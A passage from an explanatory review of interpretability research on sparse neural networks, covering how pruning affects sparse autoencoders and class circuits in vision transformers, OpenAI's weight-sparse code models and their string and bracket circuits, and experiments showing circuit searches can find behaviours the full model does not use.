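and prove that the SAE's reconstruction error can grow only by an amount that depends on ε², the SAE's original error and how sharply the SAE responds to small changes. SparseGPT and Wanda both try to keep ε² small, while magnitude pruning ignores the layer's inputs. In experiments with four language models, magnitude pruning damaged the SAEs most. The middle layers were the most sensitive under every method.

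But an SAE can reconstruct a model's activations well even when pruning has ruined the model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* tested an existing SAE on Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. At 50% sparsity with Wanda, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE failed to explain rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, but the model's perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, so it could no longer predict text. Good reconstruction shows that the activations still resemble the original ones in most respects, but the model may need the information that was lost. Gupte and colleagues also warn that the average can look excellent while 5% of an SAE's directions behave wrongly.

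*How Pruning Reshapes Features* also reports that rare concepts survive pruning better than common ones, which seems to contradict the idea that pruning sacrifices concepts like lighthouses. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma's weights, a new SAE had a close match for 76% of the rarest fifth of the original SAE's directions and 15% of the most common fifth. However, the two SAEs seem to have started from the same random weights. Rarely active directions get few updates during training, so some may match because they never moved far from where they started. The result also doesn't show that the pruned model can still use those concepts.

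### Class circuits in vision transformers

*Sparse but not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compared several of these measures in the same networks. The main network was DeiT-III, a transformer that divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Zhang pruned it with Wanda to 70% or 90% sparsity and trained the remaining weights for two more passes through the training data. As a control, Zhang gave the unpruned network the same extra training.

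To measure modularity, Zhang divided each MLP block into 12 clusters and subtracted the block's n-cut from the average n-cut of 20 shuffled copies. A larger difference means the weights form clearer modules. Zhang also looked for a circuit for each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator". Each circuit only has to predict whether the full network would choose its class.

The circuits consist of nodes, which include MLP neurons, parts of attention heads and individual numbers in the outputs of other components. There are 74,160 nodes in all. Each has a switch, and training adjusts the switches to minimise

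(errors in reproducing the network's decision) + λ × (number of nodes left on)

Zhang mean-ablated the nodes that were off. Since a larger λ gives a smaller but less faithful circuit, comparing circuits of different faithfulness would be misleading. Zhang therefore compared them at the same value of Cohen's κ:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a badly pruned network labels only 20 of 100 images "alligator." A circuit that never gives that label agrees with the network on 80% of the images, but its κ is 0. For each class, Zhang found the lowest κ among the networks' trained circuits, then found the smallest circuit in each network that reached that κ.

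| Network | Accuracy | Modularity gap | Circuit size (share of nodes) | Circuit's share of the remaining weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 83.7% | 0.27 | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| extra training only | 81.6% | 0.27 | about 15.2% | not given |
| 70% sparse | 80.4% | 0.54 | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| 90% sparse | 61.5% | 1.03 | 15.8% | 24.9% |

Pruning made the weights more modular, but the circuits became slightly larger. At 70% sparsity with Wanda, only 31 of the 100 classes had a smaller circuit than in the original network. With magnitude pruning, the average circuit grew by about two percentage points, and only eight classes had a smaller one.

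The circuits didn't become more separate either. In the original network, 2.7% of all nodes belonged to the circuits of at least 90% of the classes. This share rose to 2.9% at 70% sparsity and 3.1% at 90%.

Even the increase in modularity is less impressive than it looks. A gap of 0.54 across 12 clusters means that the average cluster has only 4.5 percentage points more of its weight in internal connections than in a shuffled copy. Zhang also made copies that shuffled only the surviving weights and left the zeros in place. The gap between the network at 70% sparsity and these copies was 0.33, not much above the original network's 0.27. Most of the increase therefore came from where pruning had put the zeros.

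### Fewer weights in the same number of nodes

The circuits shrink with pruning when measured by weights, a very different result from counting nodes. The original network's circuits contain 22.8% of its weights. At 70% sparsity, the circuits contain 24.2% of the remaining 30%, or about 7% of the original total. This is about a third of their original size, and at 90% sparsity they are about a ninth of it.

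But pruning removed weights throughout the network. Suppose two layers have ten units each, with a weight connecting each unit in one layer to each unit in the other. A circuit that uses five units in each layer has 25 of the 100 weights. If we delete 70% of the weights evenly, the circuit keeps seven or eight of the remaining 30 but still uses the same ten units. Any other group of five units per layer would lose about as many weights. The circuit's lower weight count therefore doesn't show that the decision depends on fewer units.

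Fewer connections could still be easier for a person to trace, as Arora and colleagues' 100,000 connections for a simple grammar task suggest. But the reduction wouldn't help much here. The linear layers in DeiT-III's blocks have 84.9 million weights, so a class circuit shrinks from about 19 million to 6 million, which is still far too many to trace by hand.

### Retraining changes a network too

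At 70% sparsity, the pruned network's neurons were slightly more specific to a class than those of a control network that was trained further without pruning. Specificity was measured by how well the 50 MLP neurons that mattered most for a class in the last block separated that class from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.791 for the pruned network and 0.773 for the control. Both were below the 0.853 measured before pruning, so the drop does not seem to come from pruning itself.

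On most of Zhang's measures of neurons, SAE directions and saliency maps, the extra training had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70%. In a second network, DeiT-B, pruning made the neurons less specific even compared with the control. So there is no consistent sign that pruning makes neurons clearer.

The extra training also made the network more confident, raising the average probability it gave its predicted answer from 0.78 to 0.89. Higher confidence raises the score on a common test of saliency maps, which adds pixels to a blank image, most relevant first, and measures how quickly the answer becomes probable.

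Pruning can distort the opposite test, which deletes the most relevant pixels first. If a map is faithful, the network's confidence should fall quickly, but a fragile network's confidence falls quickly whichever pixels are deleted. Zhang compared the maps with random orders of deletion. The maps' advantage over random deletion fell from 0.18 in the original network to 0.14 at 70% sparsity and 0.01 at 90%, although the raw scores seemed to improve. The pruned networks were also more fragile when their nodes were ablated. With a random tenth of the nodes mean-ablated, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-sparse one 50% and the 90%-sparse one 2%.

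These results weaken the earlier evidence that pruning improves saliency maps. Suwal et al. and Cassano et al. retrained their networks after each cut and compared them with the original, not with an unpruned network given the same extra training. The benefits of light pruning may therefore come from retraining. Fragility is a less likely explanation for those benefits, because random deletion damaged Zhang's networks with up to 50% sparsity about as much as it damaged the original. At 70% sparsity, fragility may explain some of the apparent gain in faithfulness.

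Frankle and Bau's result is less vulnerable because they found no improvement that needs explaining. Still, retraining and pruning can have opposite effects, as they did on DeiT-III's neurons, and these could cancel out and leave the total unchanged.

### How the search affects the circuit

Circuit sizes also depend on how researchers look for the circuits. For example, transformers include a step called LayerNorm, which divides a list of numbers by its standard deviation. Ablating many nodes usually makes this deviation smaller. If it falls from 4 to 1, LayerNorm makes whatever remains four times as strong as it would be in the full network. A few nodes can then have the effect that would normally take many, so the circuit looks smaller than it should.

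Zhang prevented this with a clamp. If s is the current standard deviation and s₀ is the full network's value for the same image, LayerNorm divides by whichever is larger:

max(s, s₀)

Ablation sometimes makes s much larger than s₀, so always dividing by s₀ produced numbers too large to compute with and left nine circuits with no nodes.

The clamp affects the main result. In a test on 20 classes, with networks trained to imitate the original during recovery, circuits at 90% sparsity were 0.3 percentage points larger than the original's with the clamp and 2.3 points smaller without it, though neither difference was statistically clear. The comparison is unfair without the clamp because the original network's circuits relied most on the amplification it prevents. But clamped circuits can't run on their own, because they need s₀ from the full network.

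Circuit size also depends on the order of the training images. When the search always processed all the images of a class before the other images, circuits at 90% sparsity were 6.1 points larger than the original's, compared with 1.5 points when the order was shuffled. The 15% figure isn't a minimum, since training with a larger λ gave circuits about half that size at the same κ. The direction of the result is more reliable than the sizes, because pruned networks needed more nodes than the original at all three values of λ that Zhang tried.

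### Repairing a class with its own circuit

Zhang also used the circuits to find where pruning does damage. After pruning DeiT-III to 70% without recovery training, Zhang restored the deleted weights that connect nodes in one class's original circuit. These were about 3 million weights, or 3.6% of those in the blocks' linear layers.

Damage is measured by the fall in the average log probability the network gives the right class. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and repair raises it to 0.7, the repair has undone 90% of the damage on this scale.

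| Weights put back after pruning with Wanda | Damage undone |
|---|---|
| the class's own circuit | 93% |
| the best simple score for the class | 65% |
| other classes' circuits, random nodes or weights with similar pruning scores | at most 42% |

All these repairs used the same number of weights per class, apart from small shortfalls in the last group. A stricter test used exactly equal numbers of weights in every layer and range of pruning scores. In that test, the class's own circuit undid 94% of the damage and the control undid 8%. After magnitude pruning, the class's own circuit undid 81%.

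Pruning reduced the network's accuracy most on alligators, from 92% to 48%. Restoring the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92% and reversed 79% of the damage to the probabilities, while restoring other classes' circuits reversed only 28% of that damage.

This is good evidence that circuits found before pruning are useful. Zhang identified them by switching off nodes in the original network, without using any information about which weights Wanda would later delete. The circuits still showed which of the deleted weights each class needed. The original network's circuits are therefore a better guide to what pruning will damage than the modularity of the pruned weights.

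A circuit that helps repair a pruned network may still be a poor explanation. Restoring 3 million weights doesn't tell us what any of them contributes to recognising an alligator. Two searches for the same circuit also share only about four fifths of their nodes, so there is no single list of nodes to explain. Finding many of the important weights doesn't even require a circuit, since using Wanda's own score, calculated on images of the class, undid 65% of the damage.

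Both of Zhang's networks are DeiT transformers trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, and only 20 classes have circuits in the second. Zhang pruned individual weights, so deleting whole neurons or attention heads might have a different effect. The statistical intervals cover variation between classes but not between repeated retraining or circuit searches.

Zhang suggests that pruning fails to simplify circuits because it removes weights from a computation that developed in a dense network. Training with few weights might make the network organise its computation differently, but testing this properly would require training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch.

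## What changes when a network is trained with few weights from the start?

Pruning starts from a network that has already learned its tasks with all its weights available. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead limited the number of nonzero weights during training. They trained small language models on Python code, and in the sparsest ones only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

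### Zeroing weights at every step

Each training step adjusts all the weights a little, including those that are zero. After each adjustment, Gao and colleagues kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the rest to zero, so a weight that was zero can become nonzero and be kept. Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights, which are currently 0.9, 0.05, 0 and 0. If the next adjustment changes them to 0.88, 0.03, 0.04 and −0.01, the 0.88 and the 0.04 stay and the other two become zero.

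All weights can be nonzero at the start of training. The number of nonzero weights allowed then falls steadily over the first half, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models.

This limit discourages spreading a concept out. A typical model in the study has a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. A neuron needs only one weight to read a concept held in a single channel, but 100 weights to read all of a concept spread equally over 100 channels. A penalty on the squares of the weights is the same in both cases, but a limit on the number of weights strongly favours using a single channel. For the same reason, there is little benefit in using several neurons where one would do.

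Gao and colleagues also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero, so the models aren't a pure test of weight sparsity. Some activation sparsity improved the results, but too much made them worse. Activity in the residual stream also became sparser as the weights did.

### Twenty tasks

To measure how easy the models are to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. Five of them are:

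| What the model has to track | The choice |
|---|---|
| which quotation mark opened a string | close it with a double or a single mark |
| how deeply a list is nested | one closing bracket or two |
| whether a variable is a set or a string | `.add` or `+=` |
| whether a loop began with `for` or `while` | `in` or a colon |
| whether the name of a file suggests reading or writing | `'r'` or `'w'` |

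For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means it typically assigns the right answer a probability of 86%. The nodes of a circuit are individual neurons, channels inside the attention blocks, and the points where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

The search trains an on/off switch for every node and penalizes each node it keeps. A switch has no useful gradient, because a small change in the number that controls it usually changes nothing, so the search uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. Zhang later adapted this search method to find class circuits in vision transformers.

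Nodes outside the circuit stay fixed at their average over ordinary training text. This is a harder test than fixing them at their average over examples of the task, because the circuit must also supply the information that all the examples share. For instance, it has to detect that a string is open, as well as which quotation mark opened it.

At equal pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the sparse model severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

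The sixteenfold difference is hard to compare with results that count nodes. If two layers are fully connected, a circuit with a quarter as many nodes in each layer has a sixteenth as many edges, so the number of nodes may differ much less than the number of edges. People could work out what some of the sparse models' circuits do, which is a better reason to think that these models are simpler.

### How one circuit closes a string

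Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day of work on each. The smallest, which closes strings, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses five residual channels, two neurons in the first MLP block, and two channels in one attention head.

In this task, an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it form a single token. One residual channel represents the double mark and another the single mark. The two neurons combine them into two new signals, a detector that is positive for either mark and a classifier whose sign depends on which mark it is. With made-up round numbers, the signals are:

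| Token | Detector | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| bracket and double mark | 1 | 1 |
| bracket and single mark | 1 | −1 |
| any other token | 0 | 0 |

Much later in the network, an attention head carries this information to the end of the string. It scores each earlier token by multiplying a number from the current token (the query) by a number from the earlier token (the key). It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to the score. It then multiplies another number from each token (the value) by that token's share and adds up the results.

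Here the detector is the key, the classifier is the value, and the query is roughly constant. If the query is 8, the opening mark scores 8 and every other token scores 0. In a context of 20 tokens, the opening mark gets a share of

e⁸ / (e⁸ + 19) = 2,981 / 3,000 = 99.4%

The head therefore outputs about +0.99 if the string began with a double mark and −0.99 if it began with a single one, and this output makes the matching closing mark more likely.

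The description is slightly simplified, because a constant accounts for most but not all of what the query does. When Gao and colleagues fixed the query at a constant value on all training text, the model's loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 could affect how the network handles other code. At least one node has a consistent meaning beyond the task. On ordinary training text, its value is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues picked this node as a good example, and some of the other nodes are less clear.

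### A mistake the bracket circuit predicts

The second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention channel detects opening brackets. A head with a query near zero attends about equally to every token, so it outputs the detector's average over the whole context, which the model uses as its measure of nesting depth. If this average exceeds a threshold, a later head makes two closing brackets more likely.

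Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the average also depends on the length of the context. In a context of ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates flat lists from nested ones. But if the nested list grows until the context has 20 tokens, its two brackets also average 0.1, and the model should misclassify it as flat.

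Gao and colleagues tested this on the unpruned model, and it did fail on long nested lists. They also caused the opposite error by putting a comment with unmatched opening brackets before a flat list, which made the model close the list twice.

These predictions are stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score because the circuit was found on ordinary examples, but its explanation predicted errors by the full model on a different kind of input. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. This is only weak evidence that they average over brackets too, since many other ways of counting would also become less reliable as lists get longer.

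The bracket circuit is also more complicated than its explanation. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The explanation leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 more edges. Gao and colleagues simplified the circuit by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and strengthening two of the remaining signals to make up for them. For example, a later attention block seemed mainly to amplify the measure of depth. Replacing the block's contribution with a multiple of the earlier signal raised the model's loss by 0.0007, while removing it altogether raised the loss by 0.004.

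The researchers could explain only part of the circuit for the task about sets and strings. In that part, one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the variable appears again, a second head uses the name to find that place and copies the type forward.

### What sparse training costs

When the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. But when Gao and colleagues widened the models and kept the number of nonzero weights constant, prediction improved and the circuits became smaller. Kong and colleagues likewise found that spreading the same number of weights over more units can improve accuracy. A wider model has more possible positions for each nonzero weight, so the choice of positions can store more information.

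Models trained with few nonzero weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both for training and for use. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. An H100 processor can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the circuits built for dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion in its other circuits. The training method also computes updates for the weights that are zero, and it leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

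Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as a challenge. Training on more text doesn't solve the problem, because it improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

Sparser weights don't help with every aspect of interpretation. Some nodes carry information in how active they are, as the measure of nesting depth does, and a full explanation has to account for each level. Gao and colleagues tested how well circuits work when every node can take only two values. At a given model size, circuits generally worked better under this restriction when the model had more nonzero weights, the opposite of the trend for circuit size.

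Gao and colleagues expect that this approach will never produce the most capable models. In a forum post about the work, Gao says the main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3 from 2020. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he says that having to train new models is a downside, which his group accepts because the circuits are so clean.

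### Bridges to an existing model

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense one that people already use. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model together with bridges, one before every attention block and every MLP block. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations at that point into the sparse model's, and vice versa.

The training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also rewards combinations of the two models that make the same predictions as the dense model alone. For example, the dense model may run the first three blocks, after which a bridge translates its activations and the sparse model runs the remaining blocks. A model with four layers has eight blocks, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. Gao and colleagues trained only on those that switch models once.

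They then tested whether a change to one node in the sparse model has the expected effect in the dense model. In the first test, they gave the models a double-quoted string and set the sparse model's classifier to its value for single quotes. When a bridge translated this change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote.

The second test used a node that distinguishes lines beginning with words such as `if` and `while`, which end in a colon, from other lines. Translating a change to this node made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

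These are preliminary results from two nodes that the researchers picked by hand in small models. They show that a sparse model can help find directions that control a dense model's output. To show that the dense model computes its answer by the same steps, the researchers would also have to test the intermediate steps.

### Can individual weights be explained?

The string circuit explains 9 edges on one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether a short description can specify when a weight matters across the full range of a model's training text.

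They set one weight in an MLP block to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model looked at these places and wrote up to 100 small Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. One function, for example, is true when the current word is "import" or "from". To score a function, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed the weight everywhere except where the function is true, and then did the reverse:

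recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L_∅ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_¬f − L₀)/(L_∅ − L₀)

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

L₀ is the normal loss, L_∅ is the loss without the weight, L_f is the loss when the weight is active only where the function is true, and L_¬f is the loss when it is active only where the function is false. If these losses are 2.000, 2.010, 2.001 and 2.009, respectively, the recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9.

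A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. The second condition excludes functions that are nearly always true. A function that is true at a random half of the positions would score about 0.5.

The test used the code model from Gao and colleagues, an ordinary language model called Pythia-70M, and two small models trained on simple stories. The story models come from Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), which replicated the main results but questions whether the circuits match what the models really compute. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed on text that had played no part in choosing the functions:

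| Model | Tested on one new sample | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the share for sparse models as 12–31%, which falls between the values in the two columns. Stronger language models wrote better functions and raised some shares by up to about 30 percentage points, but the sparse models did better in every version of the test.

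The two story models make the fairest comparison, since they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. The share of weights that could be explained was about six times as large in the sparse model as in the dense one. Part of this gap may arise because a sparse model has so few weights that each tends to matter more, and larger effects are easier to measure. But even among weights with large effects, 20–30% could be explained in the sparse models and at most 3% in the dense ones.

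Looking at weights can also reveal more than looking at neurons. One neuron in the code model seems to detect numbers, and the functions for its nine nonzero incoming weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases. In the sparse story model, a neuron for verbs such as "whispered" has positive weights for verbs of speaking and negative weights for verbs of thinking, such as "believed".

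The functions mostly test one or two neighbouring tokens, so the method misses weights that depend on meaning or on distant text. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best function using only the current token scored −0.98, while the best one that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. Even a perfect function would show only when a weight matters, not what the weight contributes to the computation.

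### Sparse factors of a trained model

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, looked for a cheaper way to get sparse connections. They take a dense model that has already been trained and replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

This puts a new layer of units between the inputs and the outputs. Each new unit reads from a few inputs through the nonzero weights in A and writes to a few outputs through those in B.

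Adding new units can make a computation sparse when pruning can't. Suppose each of 100 outputs is the sum of the same 100 inputs. The matrix connecting inputs to outputs has 10,000 weights, all equal to 1. If we prune it to 200 weights, each output receives only two inputs on average, and the sums are badly wrong. But one new unit can add up all the inputs and pass the total to every output, which takes 100 + 100 = 200 weights and computes the sums exactly.

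Real matrices don't factorise so neatly. Yan and colleagues therefore choose A and B to minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of real activations h, with a fixed number of nonzero weights. This keeps the errors small for the inputs that the model usually receives.

They replaced all 48 weight matrices in the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small. The new matrices had 26.8 million nonzero weights, 68% fewer than before. They then trained the nonzero values further without changing their positions, and compared the result with a model that had the same number of nonzero weights but was trained with sparse weights from the start:

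| Model | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| factorised | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| factorised, then trained further | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| trained with sparse weights | 2,884 million tokens | 3.45 |

The factorised model reached the same loss with 0.7% of the text, although it started from a model already trained on a great deal of text. The method therefore needs little further training when a dense model is already available, but it doesn't reduce the training needed to learn from scratch.

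Yan and colleagues then compared circuits for four language tasks. The two models' circuits needed similar numbers of edges for comparing numbers and for choosing "he" or "she". On the other two tasks, removing a circuit from the sparsely trained model barely hurt performance or even improved it, while removing one from the factorised model still hurt it. But this comparison doesn't test sparse training at its best, because the sparsely trained model kept about a third of its weights, compared with one in a thousand in OpenAI's sparsest models, and had no limit on its activations.

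As a control, Yan and colleagues also factorised one matrix from GPT-2 into two dense matrices whose product reproduced it exactly. Circuits made from these dense factors needed more edges. Adding new units is therefore not enough to get small circuits by this measure, because the connections must also be sparse. The result partly follows from counting edges, since each unit in a dense factorisation has an edge to almost every input and output.

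The method also worked on Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, but Yan and colleagues replaced only one of its matrices. They warn that the factors aren't unique. A different starting point, text sample or level of sparsity can give different units, so a circuit made of these units is one possible description of the computation.

### Does training organise the computation?

If Zhang is right that pruning only removes weights from an existing organisation, that would explain why sparse language models had simpler circuits and pruned vision transformers did not. Zhang also points to convolutional networks that researchers had trained to form clusters. Their class circuits became smaller, but the clusters were no more specialised for particular classes.

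Training with sparse activations instead of sparse weights gives further support. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories with dense weights, but allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time. To test whether the neurons were interpretable, they had a language model describe what activates each one and then use the description to sort new examples. It sorted correctly 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width. Guessing would give 50%. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction.

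When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP block to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. The same function can therefore have a clear or an entangled representation, depending on the constraints imposed during training.

None of these studies compares sparse training with pruning in the same model. Zhang pruned image classifiers to 70% or 90% sparsity and counted nodes, while Gao and colleagues trained language models to as much as 99.9% sparsity and counted edges. Their results could differ because of the type of model, the amount of sparsity or what they counted. Small circuits don't always require sparse training. Arora and colleagues found that a circuit on the order of 100 neurons was enough to control subject–verb agreement in an ordinary dense model, although the connections between neurons were far from sparse.

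Training and pruning are also less distinct than Zhang's explanation suggests. Gao and colleagues start with dense weights and remove the smallest ones as training goes on, much as gradual pruning does. The main difference is that their network hasn't yet learned a stable way to do its tasks when the removal begins. When they instead reached the final sparsity within the first few steps, the models ended up with a similar loss, so a long dense phase doesn't seem essential for performance.

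The results from Yan and colleagues suggest a narrower version of Zhang's explanation. If a trained dense model can be rewritten with sparse connections using little extra training, dense training doesn't rule out a sparse description of what the model computes. Pruning may miss that description because it has to keep the original units, and a computation that is sparse in one set of units can be dense in another.

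## Can pruning find a circuit that the network does not use?

Pruning can create an ability as well as isolate one. Suppose four random connections carry x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂ to an output that adds them up, so the output is always zero. If we delete −x₁ and −x₂, the output becomes x₁ + x₂, and if we delete −x₁ and x₂, it becomes x₁ − x₂. Either deletion gives the network a function it didn't compute before, without changing the remaining weights.

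A search for a circuit makes many such choices and keeps the ones that improve performance on the task, much as training keeps changes to the weights that improve performance. The search can therefore find a circuit that does the task well but in a different way from the full network.

### Masks on random networks

A mask is a list of which weights in a network to keep and which to delete. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then made a mask that kept the weights that ended up large. They applied this mask to the untrained network, leaving the kept weights at their random starting values. Accuracy rose from about 10%, which is no better than guessing, to nearly 40%. A mask that favoured large weights that had also kept their sign during training raised accuracy to about 79%.

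Their explanation is that "masking is training". Many of the weights that the mask sets to zero were already moving towards zero during training, so masking them moves the network in the direction that training would have taken it.

Zhou and colleagues also trained masks directly by giving each weight a probability of being kept and adjusting only these probabilities. The best masks reached 95.3% accuracy on the digits, compared with 97.7% for a network with trained weights. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, a masked random network reached 65.4%, compared with 75.4% for the trained one.

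In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) pruned a random network into an accurate ImageNet classifier. Their method scores every weight and keeps the highest-scoring ones in each layer. It also updates the scores of deleted weights, so that these can return. They started from a large network, a Wide ResNet-50, in which all the weights in a layer had the same size but random signs. Keeping 30% of the weights (20.6 million) gave 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights.

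Their explanation is based on counting. If a random subnetwork has a probability q of being good enough, and there are S subnetworks, the chance that none is good enough is roughly

(1 − q)^S

With q at one in a billion and ten billion subnetworks, this is about 0.005%. Even a network with only 100 weights has 2¹⁰⁰ subnetworks, or about 10³⁰. The formula treats the subnetworks as independent, which they aren't, but it explains why wider random networks contain better subnetworks.

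Researchers train lottery tickets after choosing which weights to keep. In these mask experiments, they never train the weights, so all of a subnetwork's ability comes from the selection.

If selection alone can produce a good image classifier, a circuit's high accuracy is weak evidence that the full network uses it. The parts of a trained network may well have a purpose, though. A commenter on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* made this point by comparing such a search to looking through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one works as a screw. Finding one wouldn't prove that the shape of a real screw tells us nothing about its purpose.

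### Three tasks and a replication

In February 2026, Jacob Drori tested whether pruning can find circuits that a language model does not use. He trained four two-layer transformers on simple stories. One was dense, and in the other three, only one weight in 64, 200 and 500, respectively, was nonzero. He then searched for circuits using nearly the same method as Gao and colleagues.

One of Drori's tasks is a simplified version of indirect object identification, a standard test in circuit research. In the usual version, a model reads "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". It has to work out that Tom is the giver, so Anna must be receiving the book. In Drori's version, the model only has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name.

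| Task | Start of the sentence | Next word or mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | when leo ran to the beach, | he |
| Simplified indirect object | when rita was at the house, alex hugged | her |
| Question marks | why do you want that key | ? |

The main result of the original study mostly held up. For the pronouns and the indirect objects, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. For the question marks, only two did, and by a smaller margin.

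The circuits also looked understandable. In one circuit for indirect objects, an attention head gives more weight to earlier words, so the first name counts for more than the second. A node that reads from this head is positive if the first name is female and negative if it is male. When the node is positive, it makes "him" less likely.

### A circuit for nonsense

Drori then changed the pronoun task to have nonsensical answers. The next word should be "is" after a sentence about Leo and "when" after one about Rita. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. This rule would not have helped the model predict stories, so the search must have assembled the behaviour from parts that normally do other things.

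The model may actually use some of those parts. The circuit has to distinguish male names from female ones, and the model needs this distinction for ordinary pronouns. But the connection between gender and the words "is" and "when" seems to be an artifact of the search.

The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which Drori finds "somewhat reassuring". The search also has fewer possible circuits to choose from when the circuit is smaller. In a model with 10,000 nodes, a choice of 30 can carry up to about 290 bits of information, and a choice of 10 up to about 110. Researchers could therefore use nonsense tasks as a control and count a circuit as evidence only if it is much smaller than the circuits for nonsense. Setting that threshold would take more than one nonsense task.

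*MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to search for circuits, warns that a highly faithful circuit can be an artefact of the search's reward. One of its checks compares a circuit with random ones of the same size. The nonsense circuit would probably pass this check, because 30 random nodes are unlikely to solve the task. Another check removes the circuit from the full model to see whether the behaviour collapses. The nonsense circuit should fail this check, because the full model doesn't show the behaviour even with the circuit in place.

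### Missing steps and new roles

The circuit for ordinary pronouns leaves out a step that the full model performs. In the full model, an attention head attends mainly to the name when the model predicts the pronoun. The circuit contains none of the nodes that control where this head attends, so the head gives every token the same weight. The circuit still works because the nodes the head copies from are active almost only on names. If there are seven tokens, the name gets one seventh of the head's attention, and the other tokens contribute almost nothing.

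The circuit includes part of the correct route from the name to the pronoun. But anyone who read only the circuit would wrongly conclude that the model averages over the whole sentence.

Drori also found nodes that behave differently in the circuit and in the full model. One is negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the full model. This difference could be fairly harmless. Suppose the node is normally 1 for male names and 0 for female ones. If pruning removes an input that adds 1 for every name, the values become 0 and −1, and the node separates the two groups just as well.

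Two other examples are more serious. In one circuit, a node's activation at the end of the sentence depends on the gender of the first name and helps choose the pronoun. In the full model, its activation there doesn't depend on the first name, so it can't play that role. In another circuit, a node separates questions from statements, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question or a statement. A researcher who labelled these nodes from their behaviour in the circuits would be wrong about what they do in the full model.

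### The right answers by the wrong rule

For the indirect objects, Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. Two rules fit all of these sentences. The good rule is to match the gender of the first name, and the bad rule is to choose the opposite gender to the second name. They disagree when both names have the same gender:

| First name | Second name | Right answer | Good rule | Bad rule |
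|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | her | him |

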